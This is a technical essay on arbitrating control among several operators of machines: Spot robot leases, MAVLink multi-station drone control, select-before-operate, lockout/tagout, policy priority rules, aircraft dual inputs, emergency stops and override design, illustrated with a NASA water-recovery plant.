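An operator who can't wait for a lease to expire can take it without the owner's agreement. Boston Dynamics advises that only a person should do this, and only if they know what they are taking control from. The displaced program can detect that it has lost the lease when the robot rejects its next command or renewal.

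Ownership is organized as a tree, as in NASA's rule. The "body" lease covers the whole robot, and below it are separate resources for the arm, the gripper and the legs. Most programs hold the body lease, and the robot determines which resources each command needs.

### How the robot rejects an outdated holder

Expiry and forced takeover create a new hazard, because the old holder may not detect that it has lost control. A tablet that has been out of radio range might reconnect and send a walk command while a technician is relying on another program to keep the robot still.

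Spot guards against this with sequence numbers. Each new lease gets a higher root number than the last. A program can also delegate its control to another service by making a sub-lease, which adds a number to the end of the sequence. Boston Dynamics describes a case in which a program takes control from a tablet and delegates it to the robot's navigation service, which in turn delegates it to the service that executes commands. With illustrative numbers, the sequences might run as follows:

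| Event | Sequence |
|---|---|
| The tablet holds the lease | [5] |
| A program takes the lease | [6] |
| The program delegates to the navigation service | [6, 1] |
| The navigation service delegates to the command service | [6, 1, 1] |
| The tablet sends a command under its old lease | [5, 13] |

The robot compares two sequences from left to right, and the first number that differs determines which is newer. Since 5 is less than 6, it rejects the tablet's command regardless of the 13. Its reply includes the current owner and the most recent lease, so the tablet's software can show the operator who has taken over.

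The program that acquired the lease remains responsible for returning it, so the navigation service should not return it after finishing its part of the job. Each lease lists the programs that have held it, which helps developers trace a chain of delegation.

The same numbers put one holder's commands in order. A command with the sequence [6, 1, 11] replaces one with [6, 1, 10], and if the older command arrives late, the robot ignores it. Boston Dynamics compares the scheme to a Lamport clock, a counter that orders events on a network without relying on the machines' clocks to agree. Each lease belongs to an "epoch", and the robot compares numbers only within an epoch.

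NASA's manager did not need these numbers as long as an authorization ended only when its holder released it. A plant that let authorizations expire would need something similar. Otherwise, a delayed command from an engineer whose authorization had expired could start a pump that the next engineer had opened up.

### Several ground stations and one drone

Taking control without asking can be dangerous when the current operator is the only person who can see the machine. In *development.xml*, the developer peterbarker opened a discussion of how several operators should share a drone running ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. One participant described a flight between two distant landing sites. The operator at the first site launches the drone and passes it to the operator at the second partway through, because each can oversee only their own site.

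Many drones and ground stations communicate through MAVLink, a shared set of message formats. MAVLink's common message set contains an older request for control, in which a ground station sends a passkey of up to 25 characters. The drone can refuse if the passkey is wrong, if it doesn't support the encryption method, or if it is "already under control". Neither the request nor the reply provides a way to tell the current operator that somebody else wants control.

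A newer MAVLink protocol adds a way to lock out other commanders. Its first version was available by February 2025, and the project had merged a revision by late May 2026. In November 2026, MAVLink's *Dialect*, the page that defines proposed messages, still labelled the protocol a work in progress and warned against using it in stable production systems. In December 2026, MAVLink's common message set did not yet include it.

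The drone broadcasts its control status about once a second and whenever the status changes. The broadcast identifies the station in control and shows whether another station may take over without permission. One component on the drone, usually the autopilot, acts as "system manager" and decides on requests for control. The other components use the system manager's broadcast to identify the station in control. The company that assembles the drone must ensure it has only one system manager, for the same reason that NASA kept one record.

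Suppose Ann is flying the drone and Ben wants it. If Ann has allowed takeover, or if no station is in control, the system manager grants Ben's request immediately. Otherwise the request goes through these steps:

1. The system manager refuses Ben and forwards his request to Ann's station.
2. Both screens show a countdown, which Ben can set to between 3 and 60 seconds. He can't send another request until it ends.
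3. Ann ignores the request, releases the drone or allows takeover.
4. If she allows takeover, Ben has 10 seconds to ask again and get control. After that, her station withdraws the permission.

*Add support for multi-GCS operation* (Davidsastresas, 2025) added this procedure to QGroundControl, a ground control station (GCS) program. A reviewer asked why Ben had to act twice. Davidsastresas replied that Ben can't know when Ann will agree, so an automatic transfer could give him control when he wasn't expecting it. The 10-second limit prevents Ann from forgetting that she left the drone open to takeover.

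Ann's own station has to enforce the limit. If her laptop crashed just after she allowed takeover, nothing in the published procedure would make the drone withdraw the permission.

### Which commands stay open to other stations

An earlier edition of MAVLink's *Dialect* allowed only one station to command the drone. ArduPilot's developers wanted to let several stations command it at the same time, so the revised edition supports both arrangements.

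| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Stations that may command | One | One, or a main station and several secondary ones |
| Status broadcast | The station in control and whether takeover is allowed | The main station, up to ten secondary ones and whether takeover is allowed |
| Reply to a command from any other station | A general failure code | A specific "not in control" code |
| Loss of every station in control | No rule given | The drone starts its lost-station failsafe and broadcasts that it has no owner |

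In the shared arrangement, only the main station has manual control, such as steering with a joystick. Secondary stations can send most other commands that change what the drone does. A station with no role in control can still request telemetry, the drone's reports on its position and condition. *Multi GCS update* (Davidsastresas, 2026) proposed the matching changes to QGroundControl in June 2026. In that version, secondary stations can send commands and missions, which are planned routes and tasks. QGroundControl blocks joystick commands from any station that lacks control, unless nobody controls the drone.

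The division still allows conflicts between operators. In peterbarker's discussion, a participant called lthall separated controls that only one person can sensibly use at a time from information that everyone can share. Manual steering and streams of position commands need a single sender, or the drone will receive contradictory instructions. Any number of people can read telemetry or download a log. Missions, parameters and flight boundaries are harder to classify because several stations can technically edit them, but one operator may undo another's work. The revised protocol lets secondary stations edit missions, so two operators with equal rights could still replace each other's routes.

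Some teams want finer distinctions. In peterbarker's long-distance flights near Canberra, two laptops must always be able to command the drone, though only one may steer it manually. A third device, a hand-held controller, should be able to read the drone's parameters but not change the mission. Another participant pointed out that the new messages can transfer only full control, except where a payload such as a camera manages who controls it. Davidsastresas wanted to test the simpler protocol first, because finer permissions would take months to design. That order seems reasonable, but lthall fairly objects that the messages will be hard to change once MAVLink moves them into its common set.

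Station numbering also limits how precisely an operator can choose which stations share control. QGroundControl's proposed version requests shared control for a continuous range of station numbers. If an operator lists stations 200 and 254, the request also covers the 53 numbers between them. The program warns the operator about this.

While at least one station in control remains connected, the drone counts itself as connected and all its owners keep their roles, even those that have dropped out. This lets an operator lose the link briefly without triggering the failsafe, but it could also leave an absent main station as the only one entitled to steer. lthall proposed letting another authorized station act as the main one until the original returns. Spot avoids this problem by making its lease available to others, but the original holder then has no special right to get it back.

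The protocol also does not lock out software on the drone itself. Many drones carry a companion computer that plans routes or processes images. It shares the drone's identification number, so the other components accept its commands no matter who is in control. peterbarker asked how an operator would stop a misbehaving companion computer. The protocol's designers answered that the computer is part of the vehicle and that treating it as another operator would make the problem unsolvable. This keeps the protocol simple, but after a pilot has locked out other stations, a program on board may still send commands that conflict with the pilot's.

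Davidsastresas tested both versions of the QGroundControl software with simulated drones, so the tests show that the messages work but not how pilots behave under pressure. The protocol does not address security, and it assumes that the operators are cooperating and in direct contact. MAVLink advises the two pilots to agree outside the protocol on how to hand over control safely.

### Reserving a circuit breaker for one command

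Power system operators use a much shorter lock when they switch equipment remotely. In select-before-operate, one of the control methods in IEC 61850, the operator's software reserves a device before commanding it.

Suppose Ann wants to open a circuit breaker. Her software sends a "select" message to the relay. The relay checks that she may command the breaker and that nobody else has selected it, then reserves it for her and starts a timer. Her software then sends "operate", which the relay accepts only from the sender that made the selection. In the more secure version, the first message also contains the intended action and the second has to match it, so the relay rejects a command to close the breaker if the selection was to open it.

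If Ben tries to select the same breaker in the meantime, the relay rejects his request because the breaker is already selected. The selection normally ends when the breaker operates, Ann cancels, or the timer runs out, so a lost connection blocks the breaker only briefly. Ben has no command for taking over Ann's selection, but the timer is so short that he seldom needs one.

The two steps also help catch mistakes. Ann can check that she has selected the right breaker before anything moves, and a single corrupted message is less likely to operate the wrong one. IEC 61850 permits direct commands without selection, so this protection exists only where the utility has configured it.

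A lock on one breaker does not prevent conflicting commands to two breakers on the same line. The standard therefore includes a refusal reason, "1-of-n control", for substations that allow only one switching operation at a time. The relays can also apply interlocks, rules that block a switching operation when the position of other equipment would make it dangerous. These measures address the same problem as NASA's second condition, which is that two commands to different devices can affect the same part of the system.

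The reservation ends once Ann's command is complete, so it can't keep the breaker open for the next four hours while a technician works on the line.

### A padlock that does not expire

People working on the equipment itself use a physical lock. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the general rules in standard 1910.147, usually called lockout/tagout. A separate standard, 1910.269, sets similar requirements for power stations and networks under a utility's exclusive control.

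Before repairing a pump, a worker shuts it down and isolates it from its energy source, for example by opening an electrical disconnect switch. She puts her own padlock on the switch and keeps the key. She then makes safe any stored energy, such as pressure in a pipe, and checks that the isolation has worked. If the switch can't take a lock, the employer may use a warning tag, but a tag doesn't physically stop anyone from turning the switch back on.

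OSHA does not count push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices as energy-isolating devices. By the same reasoning, a lock in supervisory software cannot replace the padlock, because it blocks commands but leaves the power connected. An engineer replacing NASA's membranes would need both. The software lock would stop the controller and her colleagues from making plans that relied on equipment that was out of service, and the padlock would protect her if the software failed.

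Several people can lock the same switch. Each worker attaches a personal padlock to a shared hasp, or to a box that holds the key to the main lock, and removes it when finished. The pump stays off until the last person removes their lock. Two people who need the same pump off can therefore finish at different times, a case that NASA's concurrency condition could only disallow.

Normally, only the worker who attached a lock may remove it. If she is unavailable, her employer may have it removed under a documented procedure that gives equivalent safety, and the people who carry it out need training in it. At a minimum, the employer must:

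- verify that she is not at the facility;
- make all reasonable efforts to contact her and tell her about the removal;
- make sure she knows about it before she resumes work there.

The last requirement, like Spot's sequence numbers, guards against relying on a lock or lease that is no longer valid. The robot can automatically reject a command from a tablet with an outdated lease, but somebody has to tell a returning worker who believes her lock is still in place that it is gone before she reaches into the pump.

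A lease expires when a remote program stops responding, because the program has most likely crashed or lost its connection, and keeping the lock would only prevent others from taking control. A padlock stays on if a worker stops responding, since she may be inside the machine. A water plant could therefore use a lease for an extra slough that an engineer orders from her desk, but it should not let an authorization for membrane replacement expire on a timer.

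| System | Holder | Scope | Expiry | Forced takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's authorization manager | One person for each scope | A subsystem or the whole plant | None; lasts until release | Not available in 2004 |
| Spot lease | One program for each resource | The whole robot, or its arm, gripper or legs | Another program may acquire it after renewals stop | Yes, without the holder's agreement |
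| MAVLink, one station in control | One ground station | The drone, or a component with its own owner | Ends when the drone loses that station | Only if the holder has allowed takeover |
| MAVLink, shared control | One main station and several secondary ones | Manual control for the main station; most other commands for all of them | Ends when the drone loses all of them | For the main role, only if the holder has allowed takeover |
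| Select-before-operate | The sender that selected the device | One device, such as a breaker | A short timer, or completion of the command | None |
| Lockout/tagout | Each worker with a personal lock | The machine's energy source | None | The employer, under a documented procedure for absent workers |

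## Resolving conflicts between users and overriding a lock

When two people want the same part of a plant, a lock favours whoever asked first. This rule is simple, but the first request is not always the more important one. Designers can handle the conflict in several ways:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and explain | The new request and the record of current authorizations | A refusal with reasons |
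| Ask the holder to release | A message to the person in control | A release, or no change |
| Rank by priority | Two requests or rules, each with a rank | The higher-ranked one, with the other cut back or cancelled |
| Merge the plans | Both people's goals and their times | One schedule, or a rejected goal |
| Combine the inputs | Two control signals at the same moment | One signal, which may suit neither person |

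### Refusing and explaining

NASA's authorization manager denied the second request and gave the engineer two lists, as Martin and colleagues describe. One showed the existing authorizations that conflicted with the request, and the other showed how the plant's current configuration differed from the one the activity needed.

Suppose Ann is running an extra slough and Ben asks to replace the membranes. The first list would show that Ann holds the reverse-osmosis subsystem. The second might show a running pump that has to be off. The manager would refuse Ben only because of Ann's authorization. If she had finished, it would have granted his request, and the controller would have switched off the pump automatically. Ben needs the second list if he goes ahead anyway, because he then has to prepare the plant by hand.

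Under NASA's policy, a refused user should wait. But Martin and colleagues expected a highly trained user to weigh the two lists and decide whether to ask the holder for a release or proceed manually, knowing which conflicts might follow.

The lists could mislead such a user, because the second covered only hardware. An engineer who clears the biological processor's tubes by hand needs water flowing through it and needs the controller to suspend the automatic shutdowns that abnormal tube pressure would trigger. If she went ahead after a refusal, she could correct every valve and pump on the list and still set off a shutdown. Neither list included an estimate of when the other person would finish, which people often need to decide whether to wait.

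### Asking the holder to release control

Ben can ask Ann to give up her authorization. With NASA's manager he had to contact her himself, for example by telephone, but newer drone software can send the request for him and show a countdown. If they talk, Ann can tell him things that aren't in the record, such as that she is five minutes from finishing or has a pipe open that nobody should pressurize.

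The method depends on Ann being available and on the two of them agreeing about what is urgent. Some organizations therefore give the decision to a third person. At the Rubin Observatory in Chile, software normally runs the telescope's sky survey, and engineers must request authorization to command the telescope's components directly. An observing specialist or other administrator may have to approve the request, according to the observatory's *User Authorization*. An engineer can also block one software controller from commanding another, so the automation doesn't interrupt the work.

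The observatory's instructions describe two ways an engineer can misread the software's response to a request. The software reports a request as complete once it reaches the administrator, before the administrator has approved it. An engineer can also mistake an error message for a refusal. In the observatory's example, six components accepted the change, but a seventh timed out because its authorization feature was switched off. The software reported a failure, although users can still command a component with that feature off. The observatory tells users to check the authorization display before they start.

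### Ranking by priority

With a priority rule, the system compares the two claims and favours the more important one. Pre-emption is when the system takes control from someone who already has it.

KAoS, a set of services for governing software agents, uses priorities to settle clashes between rules. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*, describe two types of rule, which they call policies. An authorization policy permits or forbids an action, and an obligation policy requires an action or waives the requirement. KAoS looks for three kinds of conflict:

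- one policy permits an action and another forbids it;
- one policy requires an action and another waives the requirement;
- one policy requires an action and another forbids it.

Each KAoS policy has a priority number and the time of its last update. A larger number and a more recent update both give a policy more weight. When two policies conflict, KAoS keeps the one with more weight and removes as little as possible from the other.

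Suppose a water plant has these two policies while Ann is replacing the membranes:

- Permission, priority 1: Ann, Ben and Carla may start or stop the feed pump and the recirculation pump.
- Prohibition, priority 5: Ben and Carla must not start the feed pump.

The permission covers 3 people, 2 commands and 2 pumps, or 12 combinations. The prohibition covers 2 of those 12. KAoS replaces the permission with three narrower ones that cover the other 10:

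- Ann may start or stop either pump (4 combinations);
- Ben and Carla may stop either pump (4 combinations);
- Ben and Carla may start the recirculation pump (2 combinations).

In symbols, let the weaker policy cover the people P, commands C and equipment E, and let the stronger one cover P′, C′ and E′. What remains of the weaker policy is

(P∖P′) × C × E ∪ (P∩P′) × (C∖C′) × E ∪ (P∩P′) × (C∩C′) × (E∖E′)

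The three parts correspond to the three new permissions. KAoS also keeps a link to the original permission so it can restore that permission if an administrator later deletes the prohibition.

The result depends on the priority numbers. If the administrator had given the permission priority 5 and the prohibition priority 1, KAoS would have cut the prohibition back to nothing, because the permission covers everything it forbids. Ben could then have started the feed pump while Ann was working on the membranes. Update times create a similar risk, since a routine edit to a permission could move it ahead of an older prohibition with the same priority.

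Uszok and colleagues instead let an administrator settle conflicts by hand, and KAoS may prompt a user to choose when two policies have equal precedence. They also planned to allow other ways of ranking policies, such as by the authority of the person who wrote each one or by a default that prohibitions always win. For commands that start equipment, that default seems safest, because a forgotten priority number would then cause a delay instead of an injury.

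*Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies*, by van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes a later version that sends the policies to a program called a guard on each robot. The robot's software checks with the guard before the robot acts. One policy, for instance, requires robots to beep before they move. Guards can enforce a rule without relying on the robots' own programming, but they only control actions that a machine carries out, so they cannot stop an engineer from turning a valve by hand.

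People and machines can also rank differently for different resources. In *Authority management in human-robot systems*, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais define the relative authority of a person and a robot over each resource that both can control. When the two conflict over a resource, their software adapts the behaviour of either the robot or the person. A first experiment suggested that such conflicts are a useful signal for reallocating authority.

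Pre-emption is harder in a physical plant than in a computer. An operating system can pause one program, save its state and resume it later. But if Ann has taken the membranes out of a subsystem, Dev can't run water through it until somebody puts them back, even if his task has higher priority. A plant that uses priorities therefore also needs a record of the points at which someone can safely interrupt each activity.

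### Merging both plans

Two people who want the same equipment often don't need it at the same time, so Schreckenghost and colleagues designed the wider NASA system around a central plan. The plan would assign activities to people and controllers according to their roles and the shared resources available, and the planner would revise it when a task failed. People would then need the lock mainly for unplanned work.

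*Two Mechanisms to Avoid Control Conflicts Resulting from Uncoordinated Intent* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2013) describes software with a similar division, built by engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The access control part shows all connected users who else is connected and who is in control. It does not authenticate users or keep intruders out, so it needs a separate security system.

Access control of this kind handles long or scheduled activities poorly. Suppose Ann schedules a purge for three in the morning and then gives up control. At half past two, nobody holds control, so Ben takes it and opens a pipe that the purge will use. Their work conflicts even though they were never in control at the same time.

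The second part of the software handles this by comparing goals. A goal specifies what state part of the system should be in over a period of time, and the software keeps a timeline for each such state. Suppose Ann wants the feed pump off from 10:00 to 12:00 and Ben orders a purge at 11:00, which needs the pump on. The two goals overlap on the pump's timeline. The software can report the conflict and reject Ben's goal or his entire plan, or it can move the purge to 12:00.

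Rescheduling is the only method in the table that can give both people what they asked for. It works only if the plan includes all the relevant activities, and manual repairs are easy to leave out. It also doesn't help when both jobs are urgent. NASA Tech Briefs describes how the software works but gives no results from its use.

A merged schedule can also go wrong if someone runs late. Ann may still have the pump open at 12:00, when the purge is due. One remedy comes from O-Plan2, an older planning system from the University of Edinburgh. In *Authority Management*, Tate proposes that anyone who sends a change to a plan should also send a list of its unresolved problems and the points where it attaches to the existing plan. The receiver checks that it can handle all of these before accepting the change. Tate notes that a clock time is an easy attachment point because everyone shares the clock,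 but it gives the receiver little information about why the tasks are in that order. At the water plant, the purge should attach to Ann's release of the pump rather than to noon.

The same approach can coordinate machines that revise their plans as they work. Clement and Barrett, also at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, used the Shared Activity Coordination (ShAC) framework to coordinate two rovers and an orbiter in a simulated Mars mission.

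### Combining both inputs

An aircraft with two sets of flight controls has to turn two pilots' movements into one command, often within a second. Normally one pilot flies and the other monitors, but either can move the controls.

On an Airbus A320, each pilot has a small sidestick that sends electrical signals to the flight computers. The sticks do not move together, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. FlyByWire, a project that documents the A320 for flight simulators, explains that the computers add the two signals and limit the total to the full movement of one stick. Let a and b be the positions of the two sticks, from −1 (fully forward, nose down) to 1 (fully back, nose up). The command is

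a + b, limited to the range from −1 to 1

If one pilot pulls back by 0.8 and the other by 0.6, the inputs add up to 1.4, but the command is capped at 1. If one pulls back by 0.8 and the other pushes forward by 0.6, the command is 0.2, a gentle climb that neither pilot wanted. In both cases, two green lights come on and a voice says "DUAL INPUT".

Each stick also has a takeover button that immediately deactivates the other stick when pressed. According to a University of Bielefeld website's account of an A320 incident at Sydney, the pilot had to hold the button for 30 seconds to make the change permanent. The airline, Ansett Australia, told its pilots to use the button when a sidestick did not seem to respond normally. Its standard procedures did not include pressing it during a go-around, when the crew abandons a landing and climbs away.

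If both pilots press their buttons, the last one to press gets control. This is the reverse of NASA's rule, which gives priority to the first person to ask. The last-press rule suits a cockpit because the monitoring pilot usually intervenes when the flying pilot has made a mistake, and because the two can talk to each other.

Many other aircraft have conventional control columns that are mechanically linked, so moving one also moves the other, and each pilot should feel the other's movements directly. BEA's *Dual inputs*, a review by the French air accident investigation authority, says several incidents have shown that simultaneous inputs are also a problem in aircraft without independent sidesticks, although people long considered the problem specific to those sidesticks.

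### The Air France approach to Paris

On 5 April 2022, an Air France Boeing 777 from New York was approaching Paris-Charles de Gaulle in low cloud, with the co-pilot flying by hand and the captain monitoring. According to FlightGlobal, the co-pilot became concerned about how far the aircraft was banking, but investigators found no fault in the controls and traced the banking to his own inputs. At 1,117 feet, with the aircraft banked 6° to the left, he called for a go-around and pulled back on his column.

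He pulled harder than usual, and the nose rose faster than the captain expected. The captain probably pushed his own column forward by reflex. Five seconds after the go-around began, the link between the columns disconnected. A mechanism on the 777 disconnects them when the pilots apply opposing forces of about 220 newtons, roughly the weight of 22 kilograms.

The mechanism exists so that one pilot can still fly if the other side jams, for example because of ice or a loose object. It cannot tell a jam from a disagreement. While the columns are disconnected, the 777's computers use the average of their positions:

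(a + b) / 2

The positions in the sidestick example, 0.8 back and 0.6 forward, would give 0.1 back. BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 777 registered F-GSQJ operated by Air France* records that both pilots acted on the controls for 53 seconds and that the pitch controls were desynchronized for 12 of them. The nose reached 24° above the horizon, compared with about 15° in a typical go-around.

Neither pilot knew he was working against the other, and the captain at first thought his column had jammed. The 777 gave no warning of simultaneous inputs. The captain eventually announced that he had control, and the crew completed the go-around and landed on another runway. None of the 192 people on board was injured.

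BEA describes two similar cases on ATR 72 propeller aircraft. Near Sydney in 2014, a captain worried about excessive speed took hold of the controls without telling the co-pilot. Their opposing inputs overloaded the aircraft, badly damaged its tail and injured a cabin crew member. In French Polynesia in 2022, both pilots kept using the controls after the captain announced that he was taking over. Once the ATR's control columns disconnect, they cannot reconnect in flight, unlike the 777's, and each one moves only the elevator on its own side.

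In all three cases, the monitoring captain reacted instinctively to what seemed an immediate danger. BEA concludes that a spoken announcement, the only protection on these aircraft, is fragile under stress. After the Paris incident, Air France searched five years of flight data from its Boeing 777s and 787s and found no other disconnection, but it did find shorter simultaneous inputs. These occurred at a rate of 0.4 per 1,000 flights on the 777 in 2022. The rate on its Airbus fleet was 0.44, but Airbus crews reported a much larger share of their cases. BEA attributes this to the Airbus warning, which prompts pilots to report.

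The similar rates suggest that linked columns do not prevent simultaneous inputs, at least at this airline. The warning helps more, because pilots who know they are both steering can decide who should stop.

Combining users' inputs is rarely useful in a water plant. Averaging makes sense only for quantities that vary continuously, and even then the result may be wrong. If one engineer orders a valve fully to its purge position and another orders it fully back, leaving it halfway could send brine in both directions.

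### The override dilemma

Any method that denies some users control can deny it to the wrong person. Software that enforces its locks could block an urgent repair, as Martin and colleagues feared, but without enforcement nothing physically prevents a conflict between users. NASA's lock was largely unenforced in 2004, so it protected users only if everyone heeded its warnings.

With better models of the plant, the manager could refuse fewer compatible requests. Martin and colleagues pointed out that this would not solve the problem, since a minor job can really conflict with an urgent one that comes up later. They were therefore working on a way to override a refusal, with policies for notifying the people affected, and hoped to improve enforcement at the same time. It makes sense to develop the two together, because a plant that enforces its locks but has no override is more dangerous in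 an emergency than one with neither.

NASA has since required a related ability on crewed spacecraft. Under NASA-STD-8719.29, the crew must be able to manually override higher-level software control, provided that switching to manual control will not cause a catastrophe. However, this requirement covers a person overriding automation. Overriding a colleague's lock raises an additional question because the colleague may be physically at risk.

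Two cases show what an override must achieve. In both, Ann is calibrating the biological processor's pressure sensors, a routine job for which NASA's manager locks the whole plant.

- **The leak.** Ben finds brine leaking from the evaporation subsystem. He needs to stop a pump and turn a valve to send the brine to a tank. Ann's job is less urgent, but her lock blocks him.
- **The mistake.** Ben sees a very low pressure reading from the biological processor and concludes that a pump has failed. In fact, Ann has disconnected the sensor. Ben overrides her lock and starts the pump while she has a pipe open.

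### Break-glass access

Break-glass access lets a person bypass normal controls in an emergency, like someone breaking the glass over a fire alarm. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on identity security, recommends approving specific people or accounts for it in advance, logging every override, and reviewing it afterwards. This advice is for recovering computer systems, but the method also applies to a plant.

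Break-glass access works well for the leak. Ben takes control at once, and the reviewers later see that he had good reason. It does little to prevent the mistake, because the system gives him control just as quickly and the log helps only after the pump has started. The prospect of a review may discourage careless overrides, but Ben believes he is dealing with an emergency.

The method also depends on people treating an override as exceptional. Boston Dynamics intends the forced takeover of a Spot lease to be a deliberate human decision, separate from an ordinary request, but other organizations have not always maintained this distinction. DroneDeploy, which makes software for drones and robots, offers an "acquire" function that takes control by force if another program has it. A University of Washington tutorial, UW Robot Learning's *Sending Commands to Boston Dynamics Spot* (2021), takes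 the lease by force as a routine step in starting the robot.

This is convenient in a laboratory where one person uses the robot, because that person doesn't have to wait for a crashed program. But an operator who learns this routine will override a colleague without noticing. At the water plant, the override button should look different from the normal request button and show Ben what he is about to interrupt. If it displayed "Ann: calibrating pressure sensors, biological processor", he would have a good chance of understanding the strange reading.

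### A supervisor or a second person

Requirement SR 2.1 of IEC 62443-3-3 covers two special cases, supervisor override and dual approval. Supervisor override lets a supervisor lift the limits on what a user may do for a set time or sequence of events. Dual approval requires two people to agree before the system carries out an action that could seriously affect the process. MITRE's *Authorization Enforcement* (2020) lists SR 2.1 as a corresponding control for limiting what users may do to industrial equipment.

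Supervisor override helps an operator whose role does not normally allow the necessary command. Ben already has a suitable role but needs access to something Ann has locked, so a plant would have to decide separately whether its supervisors can break a lock.

If they can, Ben's leak gets attention as soon as he reaches a supervisor. The remote checks in NASA's water test, made every six hours, would have been far too slow. Distance can also make a supervisor's judgement worse. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that someone at the scene may lead the response to a crisis better than a designated leader far away, and that sending reports up and decisions back down takes time. If Ben is mistaken, a supervisor who knows about Ann's calibration would probably stop him, but one who sees only the low pressure reading might agree with him.

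Dual approval gives a second person the chance to catch a mistake, so it suits deliberate, hazardous commands such as restarting a pump after a repair. It is less suited to responding to a leak, and IEC 62443-3-3 advises against using it where safety requires an immediate response, such as an emergency shutdown.

The value of a second confirmation depends on who gives it. Siemens sells control software that lets an engineer attach a "two-man rule" to a particular command. By default, every user may give the second confirmation, so the plant's administrator must withdraw that right from anyone who shouldn't have it. At the water plant, Carla could confirm Ben's command from another building without knowing any more than he does. Ann would be a much better choice, because she is the person most likely to know that the reading is false and the one the pump could hurt.

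### Notice to the person who loses control

Pressing the takeover button on an Airbus immediately alerts the pilots. A320Sim's *Sidestick Priority*, a guide by a flight simulator enthusiast, explains that a red arrow lights up in front of the pilot who has lost control and a voice announces which side has priority. The pilot who took over sees a separate light if the other stick is away from neutral, a sign that the other pilot is still trying to steer.

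NASA's planned notices would have served the same purpose at the water plant. In the case of the leak, Ann needs to know that the flow has changed before she reconnects the biological processor to the rest of the plant. In the case of the mistake, a notice that reaches her as the pump starts is too late.

A plant could solve this by handling stop and start commands differently. Ben's command to stop a pump could take effect immediately and notify Ann at the same time. A command to start one could wait for a short countdown while an alarm sounds near the equipment, giving her time to object or step back. The delay would do little harm in most emergencies, though designers would have to exempt pumps that someone may need to start at once. The alarm would also warn people the software has no record of, such as a visiting electrician. Ann would still need her padlock on the pump's power switch,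 which would keep the pump from starting even if she didn't hear the alarm.

### An emergency stop that needs no lock

Some actions are so urgent that a person should be able to take them without first obtaining control. Spot's emergency stop, for example, is separate from the lease that gives a program control of the robot. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, the robot's owner registers one or more stations, such as a tablet, and the robot keeps its motors on only while all of them regularly confirm that it may operate.

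To check that a station is still responding, the robot sends it a binary number, and the station has to return the number with each 0 changed to 1 and each 1 changed to 0. A program that only repeats its last answer fails the check. If a station doesn't answer correctly within its time limit, the robot turns off its motors.

Any station can also order the robot to stop, and all of them have to agree before it can run. A stop order either cuts power to the motors immediately or lets the robot try to halt and sit down first. When a station withdraws its stop order, the motors become available again but do not start.

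Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that an abrupt loss of power makes the robot drop, and encourages developers to use the gentler stop where possible. DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* notes that Spot also has a physical button at the rear that cuts power to the motors. Since version 3.3 of the robot's software, developers have been able to operate Spot without the software stop, so some installations may not have one.

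At the water plant, a stop would let Ben halt the leaking pump without waiting for Ann, but he would still need an override to turn the valve that sends the brine to a tank. The stop also limits the harm if Ben wrongly believes that a pump has failed, because pressing it does not start anything near Ann's hands. A long stop could still kill the bacteria, so the plant would need a gentler option like Spot's, one that isolates the biological processor from the other subsystems while keeping its own water moving.

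### After an override

An exclusive lock guarantees that no two people hold overlapping parts of the plant. An override removes that guarantee, and the software then has to handle two activities that need different configurations. When Ben has dealt with the leak, the system should not simply restore every pump and valve to its earlier setting, because Ann may now need some of them set differently.

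Martin and colleagues had begun to work on this in 2004. Their preliminary algorithms separated the changes the system could undo after an activity from those it had to leave in place because another authorized activity still depended on them. For Ben's leak, the system might restart the evaporation pump but keep the biological processor disconnected until Ann had finished. It could do this only if the record still listed her activity. An override should therefore suspend Ann's authorization but keep her requirements on file.

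## Lowering the controller's autonomy before a person acts

An authorization stops Ann's colleagues from interfering with her work, but it doesn't restrict the controller. At full autonomy, the controller compares the plant's readings with the state it has to maintain and corrects any difference. If Ann turns a valve, the controller may turn it back, and if she lowers a pressure, it may shut the equipment down. The supervisory system therefore has to change what the controller does before she starts work.

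The crash of China Airlines Flight 140 at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994 shows how dangerous it can be for a person to act without first lowering the controller's autonomy. According to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an accident summary from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the co-pilot was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered go-around mode. The thrust increased and the aircraft climbed above its proper path, so he pushed the control column forward. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode. The NTSB, the American accident investigation board, found that about three seconds later the horizontal stabilizer, a large tail surface that trims the aircraft, began moving to raise the nose while the elevator was lowering it. The stabilizer moved towards its limit as the autopilot compensated for the co-pilot's push. The crash killed 264 people,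 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer System Precipitated Japan Jet Crash, Probe Finds*.

The autopilot was working as go-around mode required, and that mode did not treat the co-pilot's push on the column as a command. The investigators' recommendations, reproduced by the FAA (2022), were to let a pilot take control by applying more than a certain force to the column, to add functions that stop a long override from leaving the stabilizer badly out of trim, and to give clearer warnings when the stabilizer moves. A pilot near the ground has no time to request control, so the push itself has to lower the autopilot's autonomy. Maintenance at a water plant can usually wait a few minutes, so the supervisory system can lower the controller's autonomy before the work begins.

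### Clearing the nitrifier tubes by hand

In the biological processor's nitrifier, bacteria that break down ammonia grow as a film inside eight long coils of thin tube. As the film thickens, it narrows the tubes and the pressure rises. If one tube clogs, more water flows through the others, and the higher pressure can tear healthy film off their walls. The controller periodically loosens the film with a burst of air, but eventually this isn't enough. Bonasso and colleagues report that late in the water test, staff also had to clean a filter and release pressure through hand valves along the tubes.

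When the pressure in a tube goes too high, the controller stops that tube's water and air pumps. Low pressure triggers a different shutdown, the one that interrupted the engineers' manual purges.

The supervisory software that Martin and colleagues built therefore suspends these shutdowns before the job and also makes sure that water is flowing. It makes sense to establish the flow first, while a problem with it can still trigger a shutdown.

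The engineers had used a simpler arrangement during the water test. The controls team changed the low-pressure shutdown procedure so that it first checked for a flag in the sequencer's memory. If the flag was there, the procedure issued the usual warning but left the pumps alone. An engineer set the flag using the text "Purge By Staff" on the plant's main display. This also started a timer that removed the flag after 20 minutes.

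The flag suspended only one automatic response. It did not check whether water was flowing, prepare any valves, or keep a colleague from starting another job on the same tubes. The later supervisory software did these things as well as suspending the response.

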